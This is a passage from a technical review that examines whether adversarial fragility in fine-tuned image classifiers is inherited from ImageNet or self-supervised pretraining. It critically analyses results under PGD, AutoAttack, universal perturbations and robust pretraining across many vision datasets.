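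Results on CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset called Alphabet support the same point more directly. Pretraining adds almost no clean accuracy on either dataset, but robust accuracy falls sharply. Because clean accuracy is nearly equal, difficult images that the model classifies correctly only with pretraining cannot explain the difference. The lack of a gain on CIFAR-10 is unsurprising because the ResNet-50 that Ilyas and colleagues trained on it from scratch already scored 95.3%.

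On four of the seven datasets, linear probing of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 gives lower clean accuracy than training from scratch. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) reports a similar shortfall for a supervised ImageNet ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, linear probing of that model reaches 91.4%, about four points below a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, while full fine-tuning reaches 96.2%.

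A linear probe can use both the robust and non-robust features in the frozen backbone. On those four datasets, the ImageNet features as a whole are therefore less useful for the task than the features a ResNet-18 learns from the target images. Some of the non-robust features may still help, even if the backbone lacks other features that the task needs.

### The same models under AutoAttack

The Pets result depends heavily on the attack. Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of the model trained from scratch falls to 5.61%, a decline ratio of 91%, so most of its apparent robustness arose because PGD-10 missed adversarial examples.

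Because the fine-tuned Pets model cannot score below zero, the model trained from scratch can lead it by at most 5.6 points under AutoAttack, compared with 24.5 points under PGD-10. Their decline ratios can differ by at most about 9 points, compared with 49. The argument above about images lost through fine-tuning also fails under the stronger attack, because the model trained from scratch classifies so few images robustly.

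On Flowers, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, the order is reversed. Under AutoAttack, the fine-tuned model scores 11.35% and the model trained from scratch scores 3.48%. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes the fine-tuned model as less robust. Dividing by clean accuracy is unlikely to resolve the contradiction. Even if the fine-tuned model had 100% clean accuracy, its decline ratio would be lower as long as the other model's clean accuracy was above 31%.

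It is unclear why PGD-10 did so badly on the Pets model trained from scratch. The gap between the two attacks is 34.6 points. Croce and Hein seldom found gaps that large even in published models with deliberate defences, and the Pets model has no such defences.

One possible cause is the cross-entropy loss. A network of 11 million weights can fit 3,680 training images almost perfectly, and further training then lowers the loss mainly by making the scores larger, which shrinks the gradient. For the gradient to vanish completely in 32-bit arithmetic, though, the correct class's score would have to exceed every other score by roughly a hundred, which would be a lot for an undefended network. A badly chosen size for the ten steps could also be the cause.

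AutoAttack includes a loss that would help to separate these explanations. This loss, the difference-of-logits ratio, is a fraction with a minus sign in front. The top is the correct class's score minus the best score among the wrong classes, and the bottom is the gap between the network's highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number does not change this fraction. In Croce and Hein's tests, this loss worked best on average with their version of PGD. If ten ordinary PGD steps with this loss succeeded against the Pets model, large scores would be the likely reason the earlier attack failed. If those steps also failed, the likely reason would be the number or size of the steps.

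Whatever the cause, a large part of the reported difference on Pets comes from PGD-10 being much weaker against one network than the other. An attack equally weak against both might still have ranked them correctly. The collapse on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet may well be real, but its size as measured by PGD-10 is also uncertain.

Both models score near zero under AutoAttack at this $\varepsilon$, so it also reveals little about which is more fragile. Measuring the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction for each image would avoid this problem, since two models that both score 5% at one $\varepsilon$ can still differ twofold in the typical perturbation size they withstand.

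### How small the perturbations are

The accuracies support reading Zhang and colleagues' $\varepsilon = 0.5$ as 0.5/255, or half of one brightness level. If the limit were half the full pixel range, an attack could turn every photograph flat grey, which would reduce accuracy to about 2.7%, the share of one breed in 37. PGD-10 might not find that attack, but an undefended network would be very unlikely to keep 40% accuracy when ten steps can move every pixel so far.

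An ordinary image file stores pixel values as whole numbers, so it cannot record a change of half a level. The attacks therefore apply only to images that reach the network as decimal values. They are a sensitive test of how a network responds to its input, but a poor guide to what an attacker could do by uploading an altered photograph.

### Backbone size and source dataset

Zhang and colleagues also looked for what makes the fine-tuned model more or less fragile. As the backbone grew, the decline ratio fell from 81.47% to 69.12%. For a model with 90% clean accuracy, robust accuracy would rise from 16.7% to 27.8%.

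Larger networks might be harder to attack even without pretraining, so the trend can't be attributed to pretraining without a comparison to networks of each size trained from scratch. The 12-point drop is also small compared with the attack error on Pets, where changing the attack moved one model's decline ratio by 57 points. If PGD works less well on the larger backbones, that alone could produce the trend.

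Results from Çağatan and colleagues give a partial check on whether larger models are more robust. They cover vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another, pretrained with MoCoV3, a contrastive method that needs no labels. Averaged over several attacks on ImageNet itself, the small transformer lost 61% of its accuracy and one about four times as large lost 51%, so size may well help. But a MoCoV3 ResNet-50, comparable in size to the small transformer, lost only 46%. With DINO, another method without labels, the ResNet-50 lost more than the larger transformer, 55% against 42%. Architecture and pretraining method seem to matter at least as much as size.

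The second factor was the source dataset. Zhang and colleagues compared ImageNet's animal classes with CIFAR-10, but the two differ in too many ways to attribute a difference in downstream robustness to one cause. CIFAR-10 images are far smaller than ImageNet photographs, and four of its ten classes are vehicles. The datasets also differ in how close they are to any given target, so a network pretrained on one may have to change more of its weights than a network pretrained on the other.

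Training settings also affect how far the weights move, and they can reverse a conclusion about source data. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024), models pretrained on the largest datasets, such as LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, ended up less robust after plain fine-tuning than models pretrained on smaller ones. Robustness here refers to accuracy on naturally different images, such as those in another style, not accuracy under attack. One transformer pretrained on LAION-2B had a robustness score of −38.1 after fine-tuning, but −4.8 when fine-tuned with the AdamW optimizer and a learning rate of 0.00001. Researchers who tried only the first setting would have blamed the source dataset for a loss of robustness that a lower learning rate mostly prevents.

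The main comparison has a similar weakness, because Zhang and colleagues report the best result over several optimizers and learning rates. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) compares networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. On seven datasets, clean accuracy was similar, but the SGD networks were significantly more robust to both random noise and adversarial perturbations. If SGD worked best for the model trained from scratch and Adam for the fine-tuned one, part of the difference in robustness would come from the optimizer. Repeating the comparison with a single optimizer would rule this out, though that optimizer might be a worse setting for one of the models.

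### Self-supervised backbones

No published study seems to have repeated the full design, with a control trained from scratch, on newer backbones. Two studies from 2025 test parts of the claim using other methods.

Çağatan and colleagues tested eight ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, seven without labels and one with them. They measured how much accuracy each model lost under attack, first on ImageNet and then on smaller datasets after adaptation. If a downstream model gets its vulnerability to attack from the backbone, the models that lose the most accuracy on ImageNet should also lose the most downstream. The table gives the rank correlation between the two drops in accuracy, which is 1 if both drops rank the eight models in the same order.

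| Attack | After linear probing | After full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate perturbation for each image | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| One universal perturbation for all images | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The linear probing correlations are what one would expect of a frozen backbone. After full fine-tuning, a model's fragility to ordinary attacks on ImageNet is only weakly correlated with its fragility downstream (0.12), although the correlation for universal perturbations remains high. However, with only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8, by the usual approximation.

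Even a true correlation of zero would not refute Zhang and colleagues, because the correlation only compares pretrained models with one another. All eight might pass on a similar amount of fragility, which would make their downstream ranking mostly noise, and a network trained from scratch might still be more robust than any of the fine-tuned models.

Full fine-tuning made the models less fragile than linear probing did. The average accuracy loss under per-image attacks was 49% after fine-tuning and 60% after probing. Çağatan and colleagues also ran FGSM, a simpler attack that takes a single gradient step. The supervised ResNet-50 lost 53% of its CIFAR-10 accuracy after probing and 35% after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it lost 67% after probing and 28% after fine-tuning. On both datasets, the other seven models also lost less after fine-tuning. This is the expected result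 if the fragility comes from ImageNet features, since full fine-tuning can overwrite them.

FGSM is a weak, single-step attack, and the choice of attack again changes the ranking. The supervised model was the least fragile of the eight under FGSM after linear probing on both CIFAR datasets, but it tied for the most fragile on average across all the target datasets and the main attacks.

Part of the fragility also seems to arise in the new classifier. Çağatan and colleagues measured how much an attack changes the direction of each model's final score vector relative to that of its backbone's output. Among the linear probes, models with a higher ratio lost more accuracy, and the ratio accounted for 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss, depending on the dataset. After full fine-tuning, it accounted for 5% to 52%. Two linear probes on equally fragile backbones can therefore differ in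 robustness because their classifiers put different weights on the same features.

### Transformers during fine-tuning

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Zhang and colleagues about where the non-robust features come from. They adapted ViT-Base, a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million ImageNet images in 21,843 classes, to five datasets using linear probing, full fine-tuning and five methods in between that train only a small set of weights. These include BitFit, which changes only the constants that each layer adds to its output, and Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules between the existing layers. They attacked the models using PGD with 15 steps and an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255, twice the limit Zhang and colleagues used, and ran the attack every 50 training steps early on.

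On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. It rose at first because the new classifier starts with random weights and initially gets almost nothing right, with or without an attack. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues propose that it later fell because features from pretraining are comparatively robust and the model learns non-robust ones from the target data as training continues.

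Their own results are evidence against this. They report the same rise and fall for all seven methods, including linear probing, which keeps the backbone frozen. A frozen backbone cannot learn new features, so the fall there must come from the classifier putting more weight on non-robust features the backbone already had. Robust accuracy also never rose much above 25%, at a perturbation of one brightness level, while clean accuracy climbed toward 90%, so much of the fragility was present when the backbone had changed least.

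A second result is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues plotted the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy that each method reached during training, then measured the area under the curve. If the pretrained features were the robust ones, linear probing should do well, because it relies only on those features.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds (CUB-200) | Stanford Dogs |
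| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Linear probing does worse than full fine-tuning on all five datasets. The area metric combines clean and robust accuracy, so low clean accuracy could explain part of the gap. BitFit and Compacter mostly beat both methods, which suggests that changing the backbone a little is better for robustness than changing all of it or none of it.

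They also offer a small mathematical model, based on the example of Tsipras and colleagues, in which a classifier combines many weak features to predict the label. To reach 99% accuracy with $d$ equally weighted features, each must have a mean of at least $2.33/\sqrt{d}$ times the label. In the model, full fine-tuning lowers this to $2.33/\sqrt{2d}$, so the classifier can rely on weaker and more fragile features. But the derivation represents full fine-tuning as adding an identical copy of every weight, then treats the two copies as independent evidence. Adding the copies only doubles every weight, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, so the requirement stays at $2.33/\sqrt{d}$ and the model gives no reason to expect more fragility.

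Networks may still learn some non-robust features from the target data. Robust accuracy fell more steeply on the bird and dog datasets than on CIFAR-10, and telling 200 bird species apart probably requires fine detail that the ImageNet classes did not. Training a transformer from scratch on the same images would show how much fragility the target data can produce alone, but the study did not include this control. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate what a model learned from each dataset, and suggest tracking attacks on both source and target images during fine-tuning.

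### Why the accuracy gain may have another cause

Zhang and colleagues speculate that non-robust features may partly explain why pretraining raises accuracy. Their comparison can't settle this, because it changes everything about pretraining at once. Suppose an ImageNet backbone brings robust features, such as ear shapes and coat patterns, that account for the whole rise on Pets from 60.62% to 89.78%, along with non-robust features that carry the same information and add nothing to accuracy. Standard training would still give the non-robust features some weight, and an attacker could exploit them. The clean and robust accuracies could then match those in the Pets table, but they could also match if the non-robust features were responsible for most of the gain.

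The CIFAR-10 and Alphabet results fit the first explanation slightly better, because the fine-tuned models are more fragile than those trained from scratch but barely more accurate. They don't rule out the second, since a useful feature can add little accuracy when the network can already classify the images in other ways.

Çağatan and colleagues examined checkpoints from the pretraining of two self-supervised models and found that further pretraining raised clean ImageNet accuracy, but raised accuracy under per-image attacks by only about one point. Most of the additional correct answers therefore failed under attack. The later gains could have come from non-robust features, or from correctly classifying difficult images for which any small change can alter the answer, whatever features the network uses.

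The comparison with training from scratch also does not prove that the fragile features came from ImageNet. Both networks learn from the target images, and starting from pretrained weights might lead a network to learn features of those images that it would not have learned from random weights. Zhang and colleagues use universal perturbations and measures of similarity between the networks' internal representations to argue that the fragile features are inherited.

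## Tests that trace non-robust features from the pretrained to the fine-tuned model

Zhang and colleagues used universal perturbations to trace non-robust features to their source, because a perturbation that activates particular features in one network can then be tested on another.

### Universal perturbations as probes

PGD computes a separate perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is one pattern $v$ that misleads a network on most images. In the targeted version that Zhang and colleagues use, the network must also assign most of the perturbed images to a class $t$ chosen in advance:

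$$h(x+v) = t \quad \text{for most } x \sim \mathcal{D}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the class the network predicts for $x$. A second network, trained for this purpose, generates the pattern.

A pattern that works on thousands of different images cannot depend on the details of any one of them, so it must activate something in the network that responds regardless of what the image shows. Zhang and colleagues also gave a fine-tuned model one of these patterns without an underlying image, and the model classified it as the letter A with 100% confidence. They therefore treat such a pattern as a sample of the features a network uses for a class. If a pattern computed on one network also misleads another, the two networks probably share some of these features.

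### From the ImageNet model to the fine-tuned model

Zhang and colleagues computed patterns on the pretrained ImageNet model and added them to images from the target datasets. The fine-tuned models lost a large share of their accuracy, while the models trained from scratch lost very little. Both kinds of model had learned from the same target images, so those images alone do not explain the difference.

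The other two results come from Alphabet, the synthetic dataset of shifted letters with random noise added. Zhang and colleagues computed a pattern on the finished fine-tuned model and tested it on the same model at earlier points in training. It already worked very well in the first batches. The backbone's weights had barely changed from their ImageNet values by then, so the pattern must have acted on features that existed before fine-tuning. A pattern computed on the model trained from scratch was much weaker, even when tested on that same model.

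The fine-tuned model's pattern looks like noise, whereas the pattern for the model trained from scratch contains recognisable parts of the target letter, such as the edges of an "A".

Alphabet is a good dataset for finding inherited features because the difference in robustness persists under a strong attack. Under AutoAttack, the model trained from scratch keeps 99.69% accuracy and the fine-tuned model 0%. Alphabet is also an extreme case, because its training images contain noise, which encourages any network to ignore noise. The fine-tuned model remained sensitive despite training on the same images. A model trained from scratch on real photographs may well have noise-like patterns too.

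The comparison with models trained from scratch has a weakness, because the one trained on Alphabet resisted even its own pattern fairly well. If such models resist universal patterns in general, they would resist one from ImageNet whatever features they had. Comparing models that started from the same pretrained weights but kept different amounts of them would avoid this problem.

### Similarity, distance and steepness

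Three further measurements support the account, though none of them singles out non-robust features.

Canonical correlation analysis measures how similar two networks' internal representations are. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ hold the outputs of a layer in each network, with one row per image and one column per neuron. The method looks for a weighted sum of neurons in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across images:

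$$\rho = \max_{a,\,b}\; \mathrm{corr}(L_1 a,\; L_2 b)$$

It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. On most of the seven datasets, the fine-tuned model was more similar to the pretrained model than to the model trained from scratch. The fine-tuned model and the one trained from scratch were more alike in their lowest layers than in the backbone as a whole. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shared edges and simple textures.

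This is unsurprising for a network that starts from the pretrained weights and usually trains its backbone with a small learning rate. It would help to know how similar two models trained from scratch are when their initial weights differ. If they are also fairly dissimilar, the low similarity between the from-scratch and fine-tuned models is weak evidence about the effect of ImageNet.

The second measurement is the distance between source and target data. Zhang and colleagues pass both sets of images through the pretrained backbone $g$ and compute the maximum mean discrepancy:

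$$\mathrm{MMD} = \sup_{J}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{source}}[J(g(x))] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{target}}[J(g(x))]\Big)$$

The function $J$ ranges over a restricted set of smooth functions (the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space). The result is zero if the two sets of outputs have the same distribution. Models fine-tuned on more distant datasets tended to have higher decline ratios, which approached 100% once the distance exceeded 1.0.

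Only two datasets have decline ratios that high, CIFAR-10 at 98.6% and Alphabet at 97.1%. The other five lie between 70% and 83%, so the trend depends heavily on these two datasets. Their images are also much simpler than those in the other five, which could itself affect robustness.

The third measurement, local Lipschitzness, is the steepness of the backbone's output around each image:

$$\mathrm{LL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \frac{\|g(x_i)-g(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}$$

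High steepness means that a small change to the pixels can change the features a lot. On Alphabet images, the steepness was 367.4 for a backbone trained on ImageNet, about 11 times the 32.9 for one trained on Alphabet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet features fit these images badly.

The ratio does not mean that the ImageNet features are 11 times as fragile, because steepness depends on the scale of a backbone's outputs. Doubling all the outputs doubles the steepness, but a classifier with halved weights would make the same decisions. Dividing the steepness by the typical distance between the features of different letters would remove the effect of scale. The figure of 367.4 also describes the ImageNet backbone before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning might make it much less steep.

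### Patterns computed on public encoders

In self-supervised learning, the backbone is usually called an encoder. Many encoders are public, so researchers can measure how perturbations computed on an encoder alone affect the models that others build on it. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, did this for eleven pretraining methods, nearly all of which need no labels. They used ResNet-18 encoders, an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255, and the attack from *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023). This attack trains a generator to find one pattern that alters fine texture and moves the encoder's output away from its original value. They trained the generator without labels on CIFAR-10 images, whatever the downstream task.

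Each downstream model consisted of a frozen backbone and an added three-layer classifier. The table shows averages over the eleven methods, with decline ratios calculated from those averages.

| Target dataset | Clean accuracy, ImageNet backbones | Accuracy with the pattern | Decline ratio, ImageNet backbones | Decline ratio, CIFAR-10 backbones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 65.2% | 12.8% | 80% | 80% |
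| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 70.1% | 14.2% | 80% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.7% | 14.9% | 79% | 76% |
| ImageNet20 | 50.5% | 23.5% | 53% | 47% |
| STL-10 | 63.7% | 36.0% | 44% | 37% |
| Animals-10 | 66.0% | 43.0% | 35% | 39% |

The ImageNet column seems to fit the distance account, since house numbers and traffic signs look least like ImageNet photographs. The last column does not fit, because backbones pretrained on CIFAR-10 lose 76% of their accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself. The loss depends mostly on the target dataset and hardly at all on the source. This may be because a pattern computed on CIFAR-10's tiny images works best on other small, simple images.

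A pattern is likely to keep working when the backbone is frozen, because the downstream model still contains the exact network on which the pattern was computed. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, also tested backbones after fine-tuning all their weights on STL-10. Their generator gives each image its own perturbation instead of a universal one. The perturbation makes the backbone's output match its output for a fixed reference image. An attack succeeds when the downstream model assigns the perturbed image to the reference image's class, which would happen about 10% of the time by chance.

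Across six fine-tuned backbones, the average success rate ranged from 84% to 100%. Fine-tuning made a clear difference only for the backbone pretrained with ReSSL, where success fell from 98.9% to 70.7% with a generator trained on CIFAR-10. The six exclude two backbones, pretrained with W-MSE and MoCo v3, on which the same test succeeded only about 73% of the time even when they were frozen. The range might therefore extend lower with all ten backbones from the main experiment.

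### How persistence depends on fine-tuning

Lei and colleagues attribute the persistence to how little fine-tuning changes the encoder. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) give the same explanation in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*. If this is right, a perturbation should work better on models that keep more of the pretrained weights.

In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) adapted vision transformers to ten datasets by full fine-tuning and by two methods that leave the pretrained weights fixed. LoRA adds a small trainable correction to the attention weights, and AdaptFormer adds small modules alongside existing layers. They then measured error rates under a universal pattern computed on the pretrained model, again with a limit of 10/255.

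| Pretraining method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AugReg (with labels) | 34.4% | 45.6% | 47.8% |
| DINO | 23.0% | 48.7% | 56.7% |
| MAE | 94.7% | 95.4% | 95.0% |

For AugReg and DINO, the pattern works better when the original weights stay in place. The gap is largest for DINO on SVHN, where the error rate was 5% after full fine-tuning and 87% with LoRA. These rates include errors the models would make on clean images, but those errors are unlikely to explain so large a gap. This is good evidence of inheritance, and it does not depend on a model trained from scratch.

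A universal pattern, which is the same for every image, may miss much of what a fine-tuned model inherits from the pretrained one. When Zheng and colleagues used the pretrained DINO model to compute a separate perturbation for each image, the fully fine-tuned models had an average error rate of 88%, compared with 23% for the universal pattern. The reason may be that many inherited sensitivities depend on what is in the image, so a single pattern cannot exploit them.

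Zheng and colleagues also tested a robustly pretrained transformer. Error rates were well below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% with LoRA. Inheriting fewer weaknesses would explain this, but effective perturbations are also harder to find on a robust source model. The fine-tuned models could have other weaknesses that the test would miss.

### Shared weaknesses between separate encoders

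A perturbation computed on one network can also work on another that was trained separately. Lei and colleagues trained perturbation generators on four CIFAR-10 encoders and tested each on eight others, all pretrained separately with different methods. The average success rate over the 32 pairs was 73%, with individual rates from 4% to nearly 100%. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a pattern computed on one pathology model lowered the accuracy of six others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, by contrast, attacks transferred poorly between supervised and contrastive networks.

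By themselves, high success rates against a fine-tuned model are therefore weak evidence of inheritance. The contrast with models trained from scratch and the effect of keeping more of the pretrained weights are stronger evidence.

### Whether the inherited features predict the new labels

If a perturbation misleads a model, the model is sensitive to that change, but the change may not involve anything correlated with the new labels.

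Suppose a feature $f_1$ equals the label, +1 or −1, for 90% of images. A second feature $f_2$, inherited from pretraining, has mean zero and standard deviation 1 and is independent of the label. The classifier takes the sign of

$$s(x) = f_1(x) + 0.05\, f_2(x)$$

Ordinary training might leave a small weight like this on $f_2$ because it does almost no harm. On clean images, $f_2$ typically shifts the score by about 0.05, far too little to change its sign, and accuracy is 90%. Adding a pattern that raises $f_2$ by 30 on every image raises the score by 1.5, so the classifier assigns practically every image to class +1.

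This pattern would behave like those of Zhang and colleagues. It could look like noise, it would work from early in fine-tuning, and the model would still make a confident prediction if given the pattern without an image underneath. The pattern would not affect a model trained from scratch that had never learned $f_2$. Yet removing $f_2$ would not reduce clean accuracy.

The patterns in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) come close to this example. Ban and Dong found that fine-tuning changes a network's lower layers least, so they computed patterns that make the first layer's outputs as large as possible, without using labels. With an ℓ∞ limit of about 13/255, the strongest version gave average error rates of 72% to 95% on ten downstream tasks, depending on the backbone. Pictures of the network's internal activations show that this version raises activations across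 the whole image and hides those that mark a car's tyres and lamps.

For a ResNet-101 pretrained without labels, they also tried the classic universal perturbation, which pushes images across the boundaries between ImageNet classes.

| Pattern computed on the pretrained ResNet-101 | Error rate on ImageNet | Average error rate on ten downstream tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classic universal perturbation | 88.1% | 43.9% |
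| Larger first-layer outputs | 37.4% | 67.0% |

The pattern tied to ImageNet's classes did far better on ImageNet, but the one that ignores classes did better downstream, so a perturbation can survive fine-tuning without targeting features that predict labels. A stronger class-based method also transferred to some extent, reaching 94.6% on ImageNet and 59.4% downstream.

This explanation may apply less to Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which use supervised backbones. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the first-layer pattern gave an error rate of only 34% on fully fine-tuned AugReg models. The easiest layers to disrupt were the last two in the pretrained AugReg model and the first three in the self-supervised MAE. Features in a supervised network's last layers are more likely to carry class information, though the classes would be ImageNet's.

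To support their speculation that the transferred features help, Zhang and colleagues cite linear probing on Alphabet, which reaches 59.6% clean accuracy (guessing would give about 4%) and 0% under PGD-10. They argue that ImageNet's visible content can hardly help with letters, so the accuracy must come from non-robust features. But letters consist of edges and strokes, which an ImageNet backbone has many detectors for. A classifier could get its accuracy from these detectors and its fragility from features like $f_2$.

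One observation by Ban and Dong points the other way. On STL-10, accuracy under their pattern fell from 55.0% after five epochs of fine-tuning to 29.0% at convergence, while clean accuracy rose from 95.4% to 97.0%. Perhaps the model gained clean accuracy by putting more weight on the inherited sensitive features. The two changes could also be separate effects of longer training.

A direct check is to find the average direction in which a pattern moves the backbone's output and measure whether clean target images of different classes differ along that direction. Researchers could then remove that direction from the output, retrain the classifier and see whether clean accuracy drops. If it doesn't, the result would be ambiguous, because other features might carry the same information.

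Fixed relabelling, adapted to two datasets, would better separate sensitivity from usefulness. The test would train a linear CIFAR-10 classifier on a frozen ImageNet backbone, then use that classifier to build the relabelled CIFAR-10 training set. If PGD had mainly exploited features like $f_2$, a new network trained on this set would score below chance (10%) on ordinary test images. A score well above 10% would mean that non-robust features from ImageNet predict CIFAR-10 labels. Repeating the test with a backbone of random weights would show how much of that score came from pretraining.

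## Downstream accuracy after robust and after standard pretraining

Another way to test whether a downstream task needs non-robust features is to remove most of them before the transfer. Robust pretraining roughly does this, at least for features that can be reversed by a perturbation of the size used in training. If those features matter for the new task, a robustly pretrained backbone should give lower clean accuracy than a standard one.

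Salman and colleagues found that robust pretraining usually gives downstream accuracy equal to or higher than standard pretraining, even though the robust models are less accurate on ImageNet. Two other groups found that robust pretraining lowers downstream accuracy. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the groups used different perturbation sizes, different kinds of target image and very different standard baselines.

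### Results on twelve datasets

Salman and colleagues pretrained four architectures on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and versions of ResNet-50 twice and four times as wide. They trained each architecture normally and also adversarially, at nine ℓ2 perturbation sizes ε from 0.01 to 5. For each target dataset, they used a grid search to choose the best architecture and learning rate, and for the robust models also the best ε. They then repeated the transfer ten times with new random seeds and averaged the accuracies.

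| Dataset | Linear probing, standard | Linear probing, robust | Full fine-tuning, standard | Full fine-tuning, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Caltech-101 | 90.01% | 92.54% | 94.85% | 95.67% |
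| Caltech-256 | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| DTD (textures) | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |

With linear probing, the robust backbones beat the standard ones by 14 points on CIFAR-10, 21 on CIFAR-100, between 2 and 7 on seven other datasets, and almost nothing on textures, Flowers and Pets. With full fine-tuning, the robust models lead by only about 0.5 to 3 points on eight datasets and tie with the standard ones on the other four (Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and Pets).

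Salman and colleagues also used ResNet-50 backbones as the starting point for detecting and outlining objects, and the best robust backbone beat the standard one on every task. However, an older standard ResNet-50 scored 0.07 points higher than the best robust backbone on COCO object detection. The detection software's default settings suit that older version better.

The search over ε allows a choice among up to 36 robust backbones, compared with four standard ones. New seeds for the final runs guard against lucky fine-tuning. But each setting seems likely to have had only one pretrained network, in which case the chosen backbone may still have turned out well by chance in pretraining.

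### The widest network

Much of the advantage outside CIFAR comes from one architecture, a ResNet-50 with four times the standard width. Adversarial training with ε = 0.01 raised its linear-probing accuracy from 79.8% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10, from 35.7% to 43.8% on Aircraft and from 65.0% to 69.3% on Food. An ℓ2 change of 0.01, spread evenly over an image, moves each colour value by less than a hundredth of one brightness level, so training against it should remove hardly any non-robust features. ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 77.9% to 78.0%.

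In the other three architectures, ε = 0.01 had no consistent effect, changing CIFAR-10 accuracy by −1.6, +2.5 and −0.3 points. So something else probably differed between the widest standard network and its robust counterparts. It is unclear what, since Salman and colleagues describe a fixed training procedure for all their models.

Without this architecture, the average linear-probing gain on the ten datasets other than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 falls from 2.7 points to 0.8. Even this smaller gain comes from comparing the best of up to 27 robust backbones with the best of three standard ones. The CIFAR gains hardly change, at 14 and 20 points. Full fine-tuning of ResNet-18 shows a similar pattern, with gains of 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100, but no more than about 0.3 on any other dataset.

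The same oddity weakens a finding about width. Salman and colleagues report that robust networks transfer better as they get wider, while standard networks level off or get worse. For linear probing on CIFAR-10, the three widths of ResNet-50 score 79.6%, 81.3% and 79.8% after standard training, and 94.8%, 95.1% and 95.5% after robust training at ε = 3. But at ε = 0.01, where a network should behave almost like a standard one, they score 82.1%, 81.0% and 89.9%. If the widest standard network scored low for reasons unrelated to its width, standard networks may benefit from width too.

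### How accuracy depends on ε

The best ε varied a lot between datasets. It was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, and about ten times smaller for most of the others. The figures for linear probing of ResNet-50 show what happens at a fixed ε:

| Dataset | Standard | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 85.4% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9% | 65.6% | 77.1% | 79.4% |
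| Aircraft | 37.3% | 38.8% | 41.8% | 39.3% |
| Caltech-101 | 89.0% | 90.5% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Food | 65.5% | 65.0% | 62.9% | 58.9% |
| DTD | 68.1% | 68.2% | 64.0% | 59.6% |
| Pets | 90.9% | 91.1% | 87.8% | 82.5% |
| Birdsnap | 48.4% | 49.2% | 45.4% | 37.1% |

At ε = 3, a common perturbation size for ImageNet models, robust pretraining lowers accuracy by 8 points on Pets and 11 on Birdsnap. The claim that robust models transfer better therefore depends on being free to choose a small ε.

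Salman and colleagues explain the pattern with an imaginary task in which two classes of image differ in a single pixel. That pixel is δ in one class and 0 in the other, and all other pixels are 0. A standard backbone should allow perfect accuracy however small δ is. A backbone that ignores all changes up to size ε gives both classes the same output once ε reaches δ, so no classifier on top of it can tell them apart. (If it ignores such changes around both images, ε = δ/2 is enough, because the image halfway between them must give the same output as each.) The pixel is a useful but non-robust feature, and a backbone with a large enough ε discards it.

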